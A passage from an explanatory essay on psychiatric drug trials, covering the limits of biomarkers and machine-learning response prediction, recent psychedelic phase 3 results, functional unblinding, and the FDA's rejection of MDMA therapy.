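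AI systems trained on the medical literature are also hard to test on old trials, because their training data may include the results. "Predicting" that iclepertin would fail isn't evidence of foresight if the announcement was in the training data. A fair test would be for researchers to publish predictions before a trial's results come out, and ulotaront's new phase 3 trial is an obvious place to start.

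## Can biomarkers and machine learning show who will respond?

Doctors diagnose major depression by counting symptoms. The standard American manual, the DSM, lists nine, and a patient needs at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. That rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients may have only one symptom in common. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* cites a count of more than 1,000 combinations, which is possible because some items cover opposite complaints, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much.

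The same article reports that over 70% of people with major depression also qualify for another psychiatric diagnosis, and that clinicians often disagree about who has depression. Agreement on the diagnosis scores 0.28, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The article compares depression to an upper respiratory infection, where several viruses cause much the same cough and fever and only a laboratory test can tell them apart. If depression also has several causes, a drug that corrects one of them will help only some of the patients in a trial.

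### A drug that helps one patient in five

Suppose a drug lowers MADRS scores by 10 points more than placebo in one patient in five and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is 2 points. If the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.2, and most companies would give up on the drug. The table uses the earlier formula for trial size to show how a test that identifies the patients who respond would change the number of patients a trial needs.

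| Who enters the trial | Average benefit | Effect size | Patients needed in total | People to test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the diagnosis | 2 points | 0.2 | 800 | None |
| Patients picked by an imperfect test | 5 points | 0.5 | 128 | 400 |
| Only patients the drug can help | 10 points | 1.0 | 32 | 160 |

The imperfect test in the middle row catches 80% of the patients whom the drug can help and wrongly picks 20% of the others. Out of 100 people, it selects 16 of the 20 who can benefit and 16 of the 80 who can't. Half the patients in the trial still gain nothing, but the trial is less than a sixth of the size it would be without the test.

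Across medicine, drug programmes that use a biomarker to select patients are more likely to reach approval. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates* cites a review in which 25.9% of them got from phase 1 to approval, compared with 8.4% of other programmes. Patient selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because companies mostly use such tests in cancer, where they often know which mutation drives the tumour and have designed the drug to block its effect.

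### Do patients really differ in their response?

Many patients fail to improve on one antidepressant and recover on the next, but this doesn't prove the second drug suited them better, because depression often lifts with time. According to the best statistical evidence, patients may differ less in how they respond to existing drugs than doctors assume.

If a drug helps some patients greatly and others not at all, scores should be more spread out in the drug group than in the placebo group. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 10.8 on the drug and 10 on placebo. In 2020, Munkholm and colleagues looked for this extra spread in 222 antidepressant trials with about 61,000 patients and found practically none. In 2019, Winkelbeiner and colleagues found that scores varied slightly less on antipsychotics than on placebo.

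These results make it unlikely that existing drugs help a fifth of patients a great deal and the rest not at all, but they can't rule out smaller differences. If about 15% of patients owe a large response to the drug, as estimated earlier from the FDA's depression trials, the spread of scores would widen by only 2% or 3%. The spread could even shrink if the drug most helps people who would have done worst on placebo, because their scores would move closer to everyone else's. Nearly all of these trials also tested drugs that act on the monoamines or dopamine receptors, and responses to a drug aimed at one particular cause of depression might vary more between patients.

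### What a biomarker has to show

American regulators sort biomarkers into seven types by use. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychiatry's progress with them. It is a position paper of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a society of researchers who study drugs and the brain.

| Type | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Who is likely to develop an illness | A gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's |
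| Diagnostic | Who has the illness | A scan for amyloid in the brain |
| Prognostic | How the illness will develop, whatever the treatment | A protein in the blood that tracks nerve damage in ALS |
| Predictive | Who will benefit from a particular drug | The HER2 protein in breast cancer, for trastuzumab |
| Monitoring | How the illness is changing | Long-term blood sugar in diabetes |
| Pharmacodynamic | Whether the drug has had its intended effect in the body | A scan of how many D2 receptors a drug occupies |
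| Safety | Whether the drug is doing harm | White blood cell counts in patients on clozapine |

To choose patients for a drug, a company needs a predictive biomarker, which identifies people for whom the drug adds more benefit over placebo. A prognostic biomarker identifies people who improve more whether or not they take the drug, and only a comparison with placebo can distinguish the two. Suppose people who have been depressed for a short time improve by 15 points on a drug and 12 on placebo, while people who have been depressed for years improve by 8 and 5. The first group improves more on the drug, but the drug adds 3 points in both groups, so selecting patients with short illness would not increase its benefit over placebo.

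Khalsa and colleagues include university researchers, drug company scientists and FDA staff. Several have a financial interest in biomarkers, including Amit Etkin, who runs a company that promotes them to investors. Even so, they report that several markers looked promising in early studies of depression but did not hold up in larger treatment trials: the stress hormone cortisol, variants in glutamate receptor genes, and C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation in the blood. Biomarkers that companies explored in early trials have yet to prove useful in a phase 3 trial in psychiatry.

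In a trial of 60 people with depression that had resisted treatment, the anti-inflammatory arthritis drug infliximab did no better than placebo overall, but patients with high CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, seemed to benefit. Other researchers then tested infliximab in people with bipolar depression who had signs of inflammation, and it again did no better than placebo. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Efficacy of Adjunctive Infliximab vs Placebo in the Treatment of Adults* concluded that the second trial had not supported the earlier finding, and that tailored treatment in psychiatry remained "an attractive yet elusive goal".

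Regulation holds biomarkers back less than many companies think. The FDA has a formal qualification programme, in which it approves a biomarker for one stated purpose so that any company can use it. The process takes years and costs more than many universities and small companies can afford, but it is optional. A company can use an unqualified biomarker in its own trials as part of its ordinary application to test a drug, and most do. Khalsa and colleagues say that misunderstanding this may have discouraged some companies.

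Psychiatric biomarkers face regulatory problems because there are few precedents for what evidence the FDA would accept, and the guidance contains little about markers that combine several measurements. Two autism measures, one of brain responses to faces and one of where children look, were the first psychiatric biomarkers to enter the qualification programme, but neither has completed it yet.

### Why amyloid tests worked

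Alzheimer's research had a similar problem until recently. Doctors diagnosed the disease mainly from memory loss and other symptoms, and companies tested drugs against amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, without checking that patients had any. In the phase 3 trials of one such drug, bapineuzumab, investigators scanned some participants for amyloid. More than a third of those without the main risk gene had too little for the scan to detect, so the drug had little or nothing to remove.

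Companies now test people for amyloid with a brain scan, spinal fluid or blood before enrolling them in trials of Alzheimer's drugs that target it. Under the FDA's labels for two newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, doctors should confirm that a patient has amyloid before starting treatment. The test works so well for selecting patients because it measures the drugs' target. Pathologists had seen amyloid in the brains of people who died with Alzheimer's, and researchers in large public studies then spent years standardising ways to measure it in living people.

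Psychiatry has no deposit like amyloid to measure. Even when a biomarker identifies the right patients, a drug may still have only a modest effect. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab clears amyloid from the brains of people who have it, but in its main trial it slowed their decline by only 27% over 18 months.

### What EMBARC found

When the disease process is unknown, researchers can still measure many things and look for whatever predicts response. In EMBARC, a careful attempt funded by the NIMH, investigators randomly assigned about 300 people with early-onset, recurrent depression to eight weeks of the antidepressant sertraline or placebo. People who didn't respond to placebo then switched to sertraline, and people who didn't respond to sertraline switched to bupropion, which works differently.

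Before treatment, the investigators recorded each patient's brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and with several kinds of MRI scan. They also tested thinking and behaviour and took blood samples. Every site used the same procedures. The investigators hoped to combine the results into an index that doctors could use to choose which antidepressant to prescribe.

Research has not produced a biomarker that doctors can use to predict who will respond. Analyses suggest that slow EEG rhythms, combined with clinical information, predict remission and the placebo response with moderate accuracy. Activity in the brain's reward circuits seems related to how well sertraline works. In 2020, Wei Wu, Etkin and colleagues used machine learning to find an EEG pattern that predicted improvement on sertraline but not on placebo, which is what a predictive biomarker should do.

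Khalsa and colleagues conclude that the number of patients may have limited EMBARC more than the choice of measurements. Simple arithmetic supports this. To show that a drug's effect size is 0.3 larger in patients with a biomarker than in those without it, a trial needs about 1,400 patients, even if half of them have the biomarker. EMBARC had a fifth as many, and its investigators were searching among many possible biomarkers rather than testing one. Khalsa and colleagues want researchers to use much larger samples in future and to hold back some of the data for checking their findings.

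### Models that failed outside their own trial

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Adam Chekroud and colleagues tested whether predictions from one trial hold in another. They used data from five international trials of antipsychotics in schizophrenia, with about 1,500 patients. Chekroud presented an early version of the work at a conference (*Why Validation Matters*, 2018). It used 125 measurements taken before treatment, including symptom scores, blood counts and urine tests.

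The models predicted patients' outcomes accurately in the trial they were trained on, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training models on four trials together and testing them on the fifth didn't improve the predictions.

A model is overfitted when it has learned chance patterns in its data that don't hold elsewhere. For example, suppose researchers record 200 facts about each of 300 patients, and none of the facts is related to recovery. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will still appear related to it by chance. A model built on those ten will seem to predict recovery well in the same 300 patients, but it won't predict recovery in anyone else.

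Researchers usually guard against coincidental patterns by training a model on some of a trial's patients and testing it on the rest. That removes coincidences, but all the patients still share the trial's entry rules, clinics and raters. If one clinic rates improvement generously and treats mostly older men, a model may learn that older men recover. That prediction will hold for the trial's remaining patients but fail in the next trial.

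Chekroud and colleagues suspected that the trials were too different for one model to fit them all. The trials did differ, with an average age of 15 in one and nearly 70 in another. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation, that the models had too many measurements for the number of patients. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials of risperidone and a closely related drug to predict which patients would have only mild symptoms after four weeks. They judged their own models by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions predicted correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

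With 33 measurements (the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient took drug or placebo), one type of model scored 0.61. When the researchers added 104 columns of random numbers, its score fell to 0.53 because the model had more coincidences to learn. With the original 33 measurements, a combination of five models did better than chance after training on only 384 patients.

Prediction across trials is possible, but its accuracy is low. The combined model scored 0.63 after training on nearly 4,400 patients. About 35% of patients in these trials reached remission. If the model identifies both outcomes equally well, about 48% of the patients predicted to reach remission will do so, compared with about 24% of the others. Hieronymus and colleagues call this far from clinically useful. They also warn that the predictions may rely on something trivial, such as patients who start close to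 the cut-off for remission being more likely to cross it.

A more basic problem is that the model predicts who will get better, not whom the drug will help. Among patients who stayed in these trials for four weeks, 36.4% reached remission on an antipsychotic and 31.1% on placebo, so most of the remissions on the drug might have happened without it. The same limit applies to *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study of 917 people with psychosis. Its models held up when the researchers moved them between two separate groups of patients, predicting remission with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66. But a doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know which would help the patient more, and these scores don't measure that.

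### Alto Neuroscience's trials

Researchers test a biomarker more fairly when they fix it in advance and use it to choose patients for a new trial. Etkin founded Alto Neuroscience in California to develop drugs this way. The company uses EEG, computerised tests of thinking, and wearable devices to look for patients who should respond to each of its drugs.

Alto's first large test was of ALTO-100, a drug meant to act through BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells form connections. In an earlier trial without a placebo group, depressed patients with poor memory had seemed to do best on it. Alto then used its cognitive tests to select patients for a placebo-controlled trial, which enrolled 301 people (Alto Neuroscience, 2024). *Alto's ALTO-100 misses endpoints in phase IIb depression study* (Boggs, 2024) reports that the drug failed to beat placebo in October 2024. The result doesn't show whether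 the memory test picked the wrong people or the drug works for nobody. Because the earlier trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether poor memory predicted a response to the drug or just improvement regardless of treatment.

ALTO-101, Alto Neuroscience's drug for cognitive problems in schizophrenia, failed in a 2026 trial of 83 patients. It showed no significant benefit on the main EEG measures or on cognitive tests. One EEG measure, of how consistently slow brain waves line up after a stimulus, came close to significance, with an effect size of 0.34. Among the 59 patients with the worst cognition, the effect size was 0.44 and passed the usual threshold for significance. Alto had planned this subgroup analysis, but it was one of several comparisons. The company has decided not to develop the drug further for schizophrenia on its own.

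Two more trials could still support Alto Neuroscience's approach, one of ALTO-300 in depression and one of ALTO-100 in bipolar depression. In March 2026 the company expected results from both that year. Quartr's *Alto Neuroscience (ANRO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) now lists the depression results for the first half of 2027 and the bipolar depression results for mid-2027.

Alto's top priority is ALTO-207, for which it doesn't select patients by brain measurements. ALTO-207 combines pramipexole, an old Parkinson's drug that activates dopamine receptors, with a second drug to prevent nausea. Alto is testing it in about 178 people who have failed to improve on two to five treatments. The company bases its confidence on an Oxford trial in which pramipexole beat placebo with an effect size of 0.87 after 12 weeks.

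### Liafensine and the ANK3 gene

The most encouraging result comes from liafensine, an antidepressant that slows the reabsorption of serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. It failed in two phase 2 trials in people whose depression had resisted other drugs. Denovo Biopharma acquired it and searched the DNA in patients' stored blood samples for variants associated with a good response. According to *Discovery of a novel pharmacogenomic biomarker on ANK3 gene for liafensine*, the search pointed to a variant in ANK3, a gene whose protein helps hold other proteins in place in the membranes of nerve cells. Patients count as ANK3-positive if they have two copies of a particular version of the gene. *First-in-Class Antidepressant Effective in ANK3-Positive TRD* (2025) reports that 20% of the patients in the earlier trials were positive.

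Denovo then ran a new trial, ENLIGHTEN. *ANK3 as a Novel Genetic Biomarker for Liafensine in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) reports that investigators at 58 sites assessed 1,967 people and randomly assigned 189 who tested positive for the biomarker to one of two doses of liafensine or placebo. These patients were hard enough to find that Denovo also offered gene testing at home, according to slides by Luo, one of the drug's developers. After six weeks, MADRS scores had fallen by 15.4 points on liafensine and 11.0 on placebo, a difference of 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.6) and an effect size of about 0.44. Psychiatric Times' *New Biomarker-Guided Clinical Trial of Liafensine for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) reports that each dose beat placebo.

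If the drug does nothing for the other 80%, its average benefit in unselected patients would be about 0.9 points. A trial would need more than 2,000 patients per group to detect that, so the two earlier failures are unsurprising.

However, ENLIGHTEN doesn't show that the gene matters, because only about eight of its 197 patients (Healio, 2024) lacked the marker. Liafensine might have worked as well in people without it. The evidence that it works less well in them comes from the same two old trials in which Denovo found the marker. But in those trials the marker had no link with response to duloxetine or escitalopram, two standard antidepressants. This favours the gene, because it suggests that positive patients aren't simply easier to treat.

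Khalsa and colleagues note that the FDA stresses testing patients who lack a biomarker, because markers found by searching failed trials often turn out to be false. Liafensine's researchers caution that depression may have no single-gene marker like those that guide cancer treatment. In April, Psychiatric Times (2026) described the drug as being in phase 3.

### Choosing patients by symptom

Johnson & Johnson tried a simpler approach with two drugs for people already taking an antidepressant, picking patients by a symptom that matched what each drug was supposed to do.

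Seltorexant blocks the orexin-2 receptor, which helps keep people awake, so the company developed it for depression with insomnia. In a phase 2 trial that Savitz and colleagues published in 2021, the drug beat placebo by 4.9 MADRS points in patients with worse insomnia and by only 0.7 points in the rest. A phase 3 trial in patients with insomnia succeeded, but the difference was smaller than in the phase 2 subgroup, at 2.6 points. The MADRS also includes a sleep item worth up to 6 points, so better sleep alone could account for part of the benefit. In a separate six-month trial, 57% of patients responded to seltorexant and 53% to the antipsychotic quetiapine, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients on seltorexant gained less weight.

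Aticaprant, the kappa opioid blocker described earlier, had the stronger scientific case. Because it altered the brain's response to rewards, Johnson & Johnson aimed it at people who had lost the ability to feel pleasure. The phase 2 trial showed a benefit of 2 to 3 MADRS points, which seemed larger in patients with a greater loss of pleasure. The company selected such patients for phase 3, but the drug still helped them too little.

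A symptom such as loss of pleasure is easy to measure, and doctors could start using it right away. But it may have as many causes as depression itself, so choosing patients by it narrows the group without necessarily selecting those whose illness involves kappa receptors.

### More data, better algorithms or a known disease process

Hieronymus and colleagues compared the gains from more data and better algorithms. Increasing the number of training patients from 384 to 4,384 raised balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.63. Switching from the worst of their five models to the best raised it by about as much. Neither gain suggests that ordinary trial records contain a strong signal that a better algorithm would uncover. The researchers argue that if a blood test or symptom score strongly predicted outcomes, simple methods would have found it long ago.

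Many weak signals could still predict response when combined. In one simulation, 50 of 500 measurements were each very weakly linked to the outcome. With 1,600 patients, a standard model achieved only 41% of the theoretically possible accuracy. Much larger databases would help. An AI system that knew enough biology to choose a short list of measurements in advance might also help, because no computer could try all of the more than 10³⁹ ways to pick 33 measurements from 217. Neither would help if the information needed to predict response was never recorded.

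Hyman (2025) puts the disease process first. He says researchers must discover what goes wrong, which treatments correct it, and which biomarkers identify the patients likely to respond. Amyloid tests and HER2 fit this view, as does the failure of markers such as CRP, but liafensine doesn't. Denovo found the ANK3 marker by searching the genome, without knowing what causes depression, and proposed a biological explanation afterwards.

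Future results could distinguish between these possibilities. If a shortage of data is the problem, accuracy should keep rising as researchers pool more trials, and the models should begin to predict the difference between drug and placebo. In a related field, an international study called AMP SCZ is already following about 1,977 people at high risk of psychosis for two years, collecting brain scans, EEG, blood samples, speech recordings and phone data. If algorithms are the problem, a new model should do much better than an old one when both are given the same records and tested on trials that weren't used to train either. If predictions stay weak despite more data and better algorithms, researchers are probably measuring the wrong things.

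The decisive trial of a single biomarker would enrol patients with and without it and randomly assign the patients in each group to drug or placebo. For liafensine, confirming a benefit of 4.4 points in positive patients and none in the others would take about 660 patients, half of them positive. Denovo would have to test about 1,650 people to find enough positive patients, fewer than it assessed for ENLIGHTEN. If the trial showed that the gene predicts response, companies would have good reason to search stored samples from trials of other failed drugs for biomarkers. AI is well suited to that search, which doesn't require a theory of the illness. If liafensine helped both groups equally, it would be a useful antidepressant, but psychiatry would still have no proven genetic test for choosing an antidepressant.

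## Do drugs with large effects get through trials and regulators quickly?

Amodei thinks human trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If so, a psychiatric drug with a large, fast effect should reach patients sooner than others. Ketamine, MDMA, psilocybin and LSD are test cases. Early studies found that ketamine could relieve depression within hours, while ordinary antidepressants take weeks. Researchers also reported lasting benefits after one to three doses of any of the other three.

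None of the four moved quickly. The table starts from the first encouraging modern trial of each drug in a similar illness.

| Drug and use | First encouraging trial | Phase 3 began | Application to the FDA | Status in December 2026 | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esketamine (a form of ketamine), treatment-resistant depression | 2000 | 2015 | September 2018 | Approved March 2019 | No patent on ketamine, so no company to pay for trials |
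| MDMA with therapy, PTSD | 2010 | 2018 | December 2023 | Rejected August 2024, refiled summer 2026 | Legal status, reliance on donations, long therapy sessions, trial design |
| COMP360 (psilocybin), treatment-resistant depression | 2016 | 2023 | November 2026 | Awaiting a decision | Legal status, then two large trials |
| DT-120 (LSD), generalised anxiety disorder | 2014 | 2024 | Planned for first half of 2027 | Both anxiety trials positive | Legal status |

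AI played no part in finding these drugs. Chemists first made MDMA in 1912, LSD in 1938 and ketamine in 1962, and isolated psilocybin from mushrooms in 1958. Psychiatrists gave LSD and psilocybin to thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970 Congress put both in Schedule I, the most restricted legal category, and research on them almost stopped for decades.

### Ketamine's nineteen years

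In 2000, Berman and colleagues at Yale reported a trial in which patients with depression received an infusion of ketamine on one day and salt water on another. Only seven people completed it. Their HAMD scores fell by an average of 14 points within three days of the ketamine and did not change after the salt water. In 2006, researchers at the NIMH tried ketamine in 18 people whose depression had resisted other drugs, and about 70% responded within a day.

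Companies had little reason to follow this up, because ketamine had been on sale as an anaesthetic since 1970 and generic manufacturers could sell it too. To get a product it could patent, Johnson & Johnson developed esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, as a nasal spray. The FDA gave the spray breakthrough designation in 2013, thirteen years after the Yale trial.

In the short phase 3 trials, every patient started a new antidepressant tablet and used a spray containing either esketamine or placebo. One of the three trials succeeded, with a difference between esketamine and placebo of 4.0 MADRS points after four weeks, an effect size of 0.30. The differences in the other two were similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. The FDA approved the drug based on the successful trial and a relapse-prevention trial. Among patients in the relapse-prevention trial who had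 reached stable remission, 27% of those who stayed on esketamine relapsed, compared with 45% of those who switched to placebo.

The new tablets also helped the placebo groups, which made it harder for esketamine to show a benefit. Even so, 4 points is far less than the 14 that made ketamine famous. The FDA's review took only six months. Most of the nineteen years passed before phase 3, while a promising drug had no owner with a reason to develop it.

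### The phase 3 results of 2025 and 2026

Psychedelics have now been tested in several large trials. *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Derman, 2026) gives the results for Compass Pathways' psilocybin. *Positive Phase 3 Results* (Kuntz, 2026) covers HLP003, Helus Pharma's modified psilocin. *DT-120 in Anxiety and Depression* (Karlin, 2026) covers the LSD tablet made by Definium Therapeutics, where Karlin is chief medical officer. The anxiety trials used the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale (HAM-A), which runs from 0 to 56.

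| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Measured at | Treatment effect | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMP005 | 258 with treatment-resistant depression | One 25 mg dose of psilocybin or placebo | Week 6 | 3.6 MADRS points | About 0.4 |
| COMP006 | 581 with treatment-resistant depression | Two doses of 25 mg, 10 mg or 1 mg, three weeks apart | Week 6 | 3.8 MADRS points (25 mg against 1 mg) | About 0.4 |
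| APPROACH | 222 with depression, already on antidepressants | HLP003 or placebo | Week 6 | 7.6 MADRS points | 0.65 |
| Voyage | 214 with generalised anxiety | One 100 µg dose of LSD or placebo | Week 12 | 5.4 HAM-A points | Not reported |
| Panorama | 245 with generalised anxiety | One dose of LSD (100 µg or 50 µg) or placebo | Week 12 | 5.1 HAM-A points (100 µg) | 0.64 |

(The COMP360 effect sizes are estimates from the confidence intervals, which run from 1.5 to 5.7 points in COMP005 and from 1.8 to 5.8 in COMP006.)

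Every trial in the table met its main endpoint. The effects are larger than the 0.24 for ordinary antidepressants in the FDA's records, and a benefit that lasts 12 weeks after a single dose would be new in psychiatry. But most patients on COMP360 did not improve much. Compass counts a 25% fall in the MADRS score as clinically meaningful, while antidepressant trials usually require 50% for a response. Only 25% of patients on the drug in COMP005 and 39% of those on the 25 mg dose in COMP006 met even the lower standard. Nearly 30% of the patients who met that standard in COMP006 went into remission after further treatment, or about 12% of everyone who received 25 mg.

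These patients were very ill; in COMP006, their current episode of depression had lasted more than three years on average. *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that those who improved generally stayed better until at least week 26. Over that period, 5.7% of patients on 25 mg had a serious adverse event, about the same as the 6.3% on 1 mg.

HLP003 did best of the three, with an advantage over placebo of 5.0 points on the second day and 7.0 points at 12 weeks. However, the result comes from one trial, and Helus does not expect a second until late 2027. DT-120 has also succeeded in a depression trial, Emerge, according to RTTNews' *Definium Therapeutics Emerges Strong After MDD Trial Success*, and another depression trial is still running. Karlin says Definium has found no patient characteristic, including length of illness and previous treatments,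 that predicts who will benefit from DT-120.

All three drugs had looked better in phase 2:

| Drug | Treatment effect in phase 2 | Treatment effect in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| COMP360 | 6.6 MADRS points at 3 weeks | 3.6 and 3.8 at 6 weeks |
| HLP003 | About 14 MADRS points at 3 weeks | 7.6 at 6 weeks |
| DT-120 | 7.7 HAM-A points at 12 weeks | 5.4 and 5.1 at 12 weeks |

The trials differ in timing and in their patients, but the effect shrank each time. The phase 2 trial of HLP003 had only 34 patients, so a smaller effect in phase 3 is unsurprising. Amodei's claim is harder to test than it first appears, because drugs that seemed to have very large effects turned out to have moderate ones.

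### Trials did not shrink to match the effect

By the earlier formula, a trial needs about 38 patients per group to detect an effect size of 0.65. APPROACH had about 111 per group, and Panorama had 96 or 97 in each of the two relevant groups. Definium and Helus therefore enrolled more than twice as many people as they needed to detect an effect of that size. They could not know in advance how large the effect would be, and they also needed safety data.

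Each patient also takes a lot of clinic time. Definium Therapeutics (2026) reports that staff in the Panorama trial monitored patients for at least eight hours after the dose, and that patients on 100 µg were fit to leave after an average of 6.2 hours. The company has now run more than 1,000 such sessions in its phase 3 programme. A more effective drug would shorten these sessions only if its psychedelic effects also wore off sooner.

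Once they had funding and permission, some of the drugs moved fairly quickly. Definium treated its first phase 3 patient in December 2024 and had three positive trials by September 2026. The Usona Institute, a non-profit developing psilocybin for major depression, started its phase 3 trial in March 2024, according to Parrish. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reports that Usona has already completed its new drug application, though the institute would not comment.

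The time from the FDA's permission for human trials to an application for approval varies more. The median for recently approved psychiatric drugs is 6.3 years. DT-120 will take a little over five years if Definium files on schedule. COMP360 took about eight, and MDMA, which had the largest reported effect of the three, took 22.

### When patients can tell what they took

The psychedelic trials were designed to be double-blind, but participants could often tell whether they had received the drug. This functional unblinding makes a large measured benefit hard to interpret. According to RAPS's *FDA issues first psychedelic drug trial guidance*, the FDA warned in its 2023 draft guidance that an ordinary placebo may fail to keep participants blinded because the drug causes "intense perceptual disturbances". In the second phase 3 trial of MDMA, 94% of patients on the drug correctly guessed that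 they had received it, while only about 20% of the placebo group thought they had.

Patients who feel the drug working expect to get better, while those who feel nothing after weeks of preparation may be disappointed and report less improvement than placebo patients in an ordinary trial would. Alva (2026) says in *Blinding, Ethics, and Safety Safeguards in Psychedelic Clinical Research* that many patients do not accept double-blind trials and ask why they should join without knowing whether they will get the drug. Hope in the drug group and disappointment in the placebo group both widen the gap between their scores.

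A simple formula gives the size of the problem:

false benefit = (share of the drug group who believe they got the drug − share of the placebo group who believe it) × improvement caused by the belief.

In a perfectly blinded trial, the two shares are equal, so the false benefit is zero. With the guesses from the MDMA trial, the difference is 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74. If believing they had received the drug improved patients' scores by 5 MADRS points, a drug with no effect of its own on depression would still appear to beat placebo by 3.7 points, about the effect of COMP360. Nobody has measured how much this belief improves scores in these trials, but in the escitalopram study described earlier, patients who knew they were taking the drug improved about twice as much as those who did not know.

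Panorama's results hint at disappointment in the placebo group, whose HAM-A scores fell by only 4.7 points, compared with 14.2 in DT-120's phase 2 trial. But scores in the drug group also fell much less, by 9.8 points instead of 21.9, and disappointment at getting the placebo can't explain that. The two trials probably differed in other ways, such as who enrolled and how raters scored them.

In 2023, Lii and colleagues at Stanford reported giving ketamine or salt water to 40 people with depression while they were under general anaesthesia for surgery, so that they couldn't notice the drug's immediate effects. Both groups improved a great deal, and by about the same amount. This would be strong evidence against ketamine, except that the anaesthetics may have blocked its effect or relieved depression themselves, and 40 patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

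There is also evidence that the drugs have an effect beyond patients' expectations. Patients can usually feel a 10 mg dose of COMP360, but in the phase 2 trial it beat 1 mg by only 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while 25 mg beat 1 mg by 6.6 points. If expectation explained the whole benefit, 10 mg should have done better. This argument is only partly convincing, because 25 mg produces a much stronger experience and so perhaps stronger expectations.

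Giving the control group a low dose or another psychoactive drug only partly hides who received the treatment. A patient who takes 1 mg of psilocybin and feels nothing can work out which group she is in, and the treatment effect in COMP006, which used a 1 mg comparison, was almost the same as in COMP005, which used an inert placebo. Some researchers think the psychedelic experience is what helps patients. If they are right, a control that patients couldn't tell apart from the treatment would have to reproduce it, and no trial could separate the two.

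The strong effects of these drugs on the mind make their benefits harder to prove. A future drug that strongly relieved depression without making anyone feel strange would be a better test of Amodei's claim. Patients who recovered might still guess that they had taken it, but their guess would then result from the benefit rather than cause it.

### Why the FDA rejected MDMA

Some therapists used MDMA with their patients until the DEA banned it in 1985. The following year Rick Doblin founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a charity that set out to make MDMA a prescription drug. No large company would pay for trials of an old, illegal compound without a patent, so MAPS relied mostly on donations. The FDA permitted MAPS's first trial in PTSD in 2001. In the results, published in 2010, 10 of 12 patients responded to MDMA with therapy, compared with 2 of 8 who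 had therapy with placebo.

Two phase 3 trials followed, with 90 and 104 patients. Their effect sizes were 0.91 and 0.70 on the standard PTSD scale, far above those of most psychiatric drugs, even though the control group received the same therapy. Although the trials were small, five years passed between the first phase 3 patient and the application, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of the treatment itself. Each patient had three eight-hour drug sessions and twelve shorter sessions, all with two therapists present, which took about 84 hours of therapists' time.

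Lykos Therapeutics, which grew out of MAPS, applied for approval in December 2023. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment worked, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The agency rejected the application in August and asked for another phase 3 trial.

Functional unblinding was central to the objections. About 40% of the participants had used MDMA before, which made them more likely to recognise it and perhaps to expect it to help. The FDA's reviewers were also unsure how long the benefit lasted, since patients entered the long-term follow-up at different times and some had taken other drugs in between. Investigators had not systematically recorded euphoria and other pleasant effects, which the agency needed to judge the risk of misuse. There were also allegations of misconduct, and within days of the decision the journal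 *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers on earlier MDMA trials because of unethical conduct at one site, where a therapist had behaved inappropriately with a patient.

Lykos called the demand for another trial deeply disappointing and said the trial would take several years. It argued that existing data and studies after approval could answer many of the questions. Its best argument was that the FDA had agreed to the phase 3 design in 2017. In phase 2, MAPS had given some patients low doses of MDMA to hide who had received the full dose, but the low doses seemed to make some patients more anxious, which could have exaggerated the full dose's benefit. Supporters added that independent raters had scored the patients without knowing their treatment, and that the FDA had approved esketamine, whose effects patients can also feel.

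Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* describes strong criticism of the FDA's rejection. The agency had also been late with its advice. It issued its first draft guidance on psychedelic trials in June 2023, after both MDMA trials had finished, and took part in a public meeting on designing such trials in January 2024, a month after Lykos applied (dates from the FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs*, 2026).

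The supporters' strongest reply concerns the choice of placebo, because no one had a better placebo, and their other replies are weaker. Independent raters still depend on what patients tell them, and agreeing to a trial's design did not oblige the FDA to accept incomplete safety records. Lykos could have collected the missing records during the trials at little extra cost.

*Q3 2026 Recap* (Psychedelic Alpha and Derman, 2026) reports that Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, applied again in the summer of 2026. MDMA's large measured effect did not prevent at least two more years of delay.

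### How long the FDA's decisions take

The reviews have been short by comparison. Esketamine's took six months, and the first review of MDMA took eight. Psychiatric Times reports that Compass completed its application for COMP360 on 9 November 2026. For a new drug of this kind, the FDA starts the review clock 60 days after it receives the application, so its target date for a decision would be around July 2027 with priority review and November 2027 without it.

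Compass expects to launch in the first half of 2027, which would require the FDA to decide even sooner than its priority-review target. That is possible, since Compass submitted its application in parts and the agency began inspecting sites in September. But the DEA and individual states must also reschedule the drug before the launch.

Xanomeline-trospium is the only recent psychiatric drug with a new mechanism that had an effect size of about 0.6, succeeded in two phase 3 trials, and didn't cause a psychedelic experience that could confuse the results. The FDA still took about a year to approve it. A clear benefit makes approval more likely, but it doesn't by itself speed up the review.

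### What the COVID vaccines had

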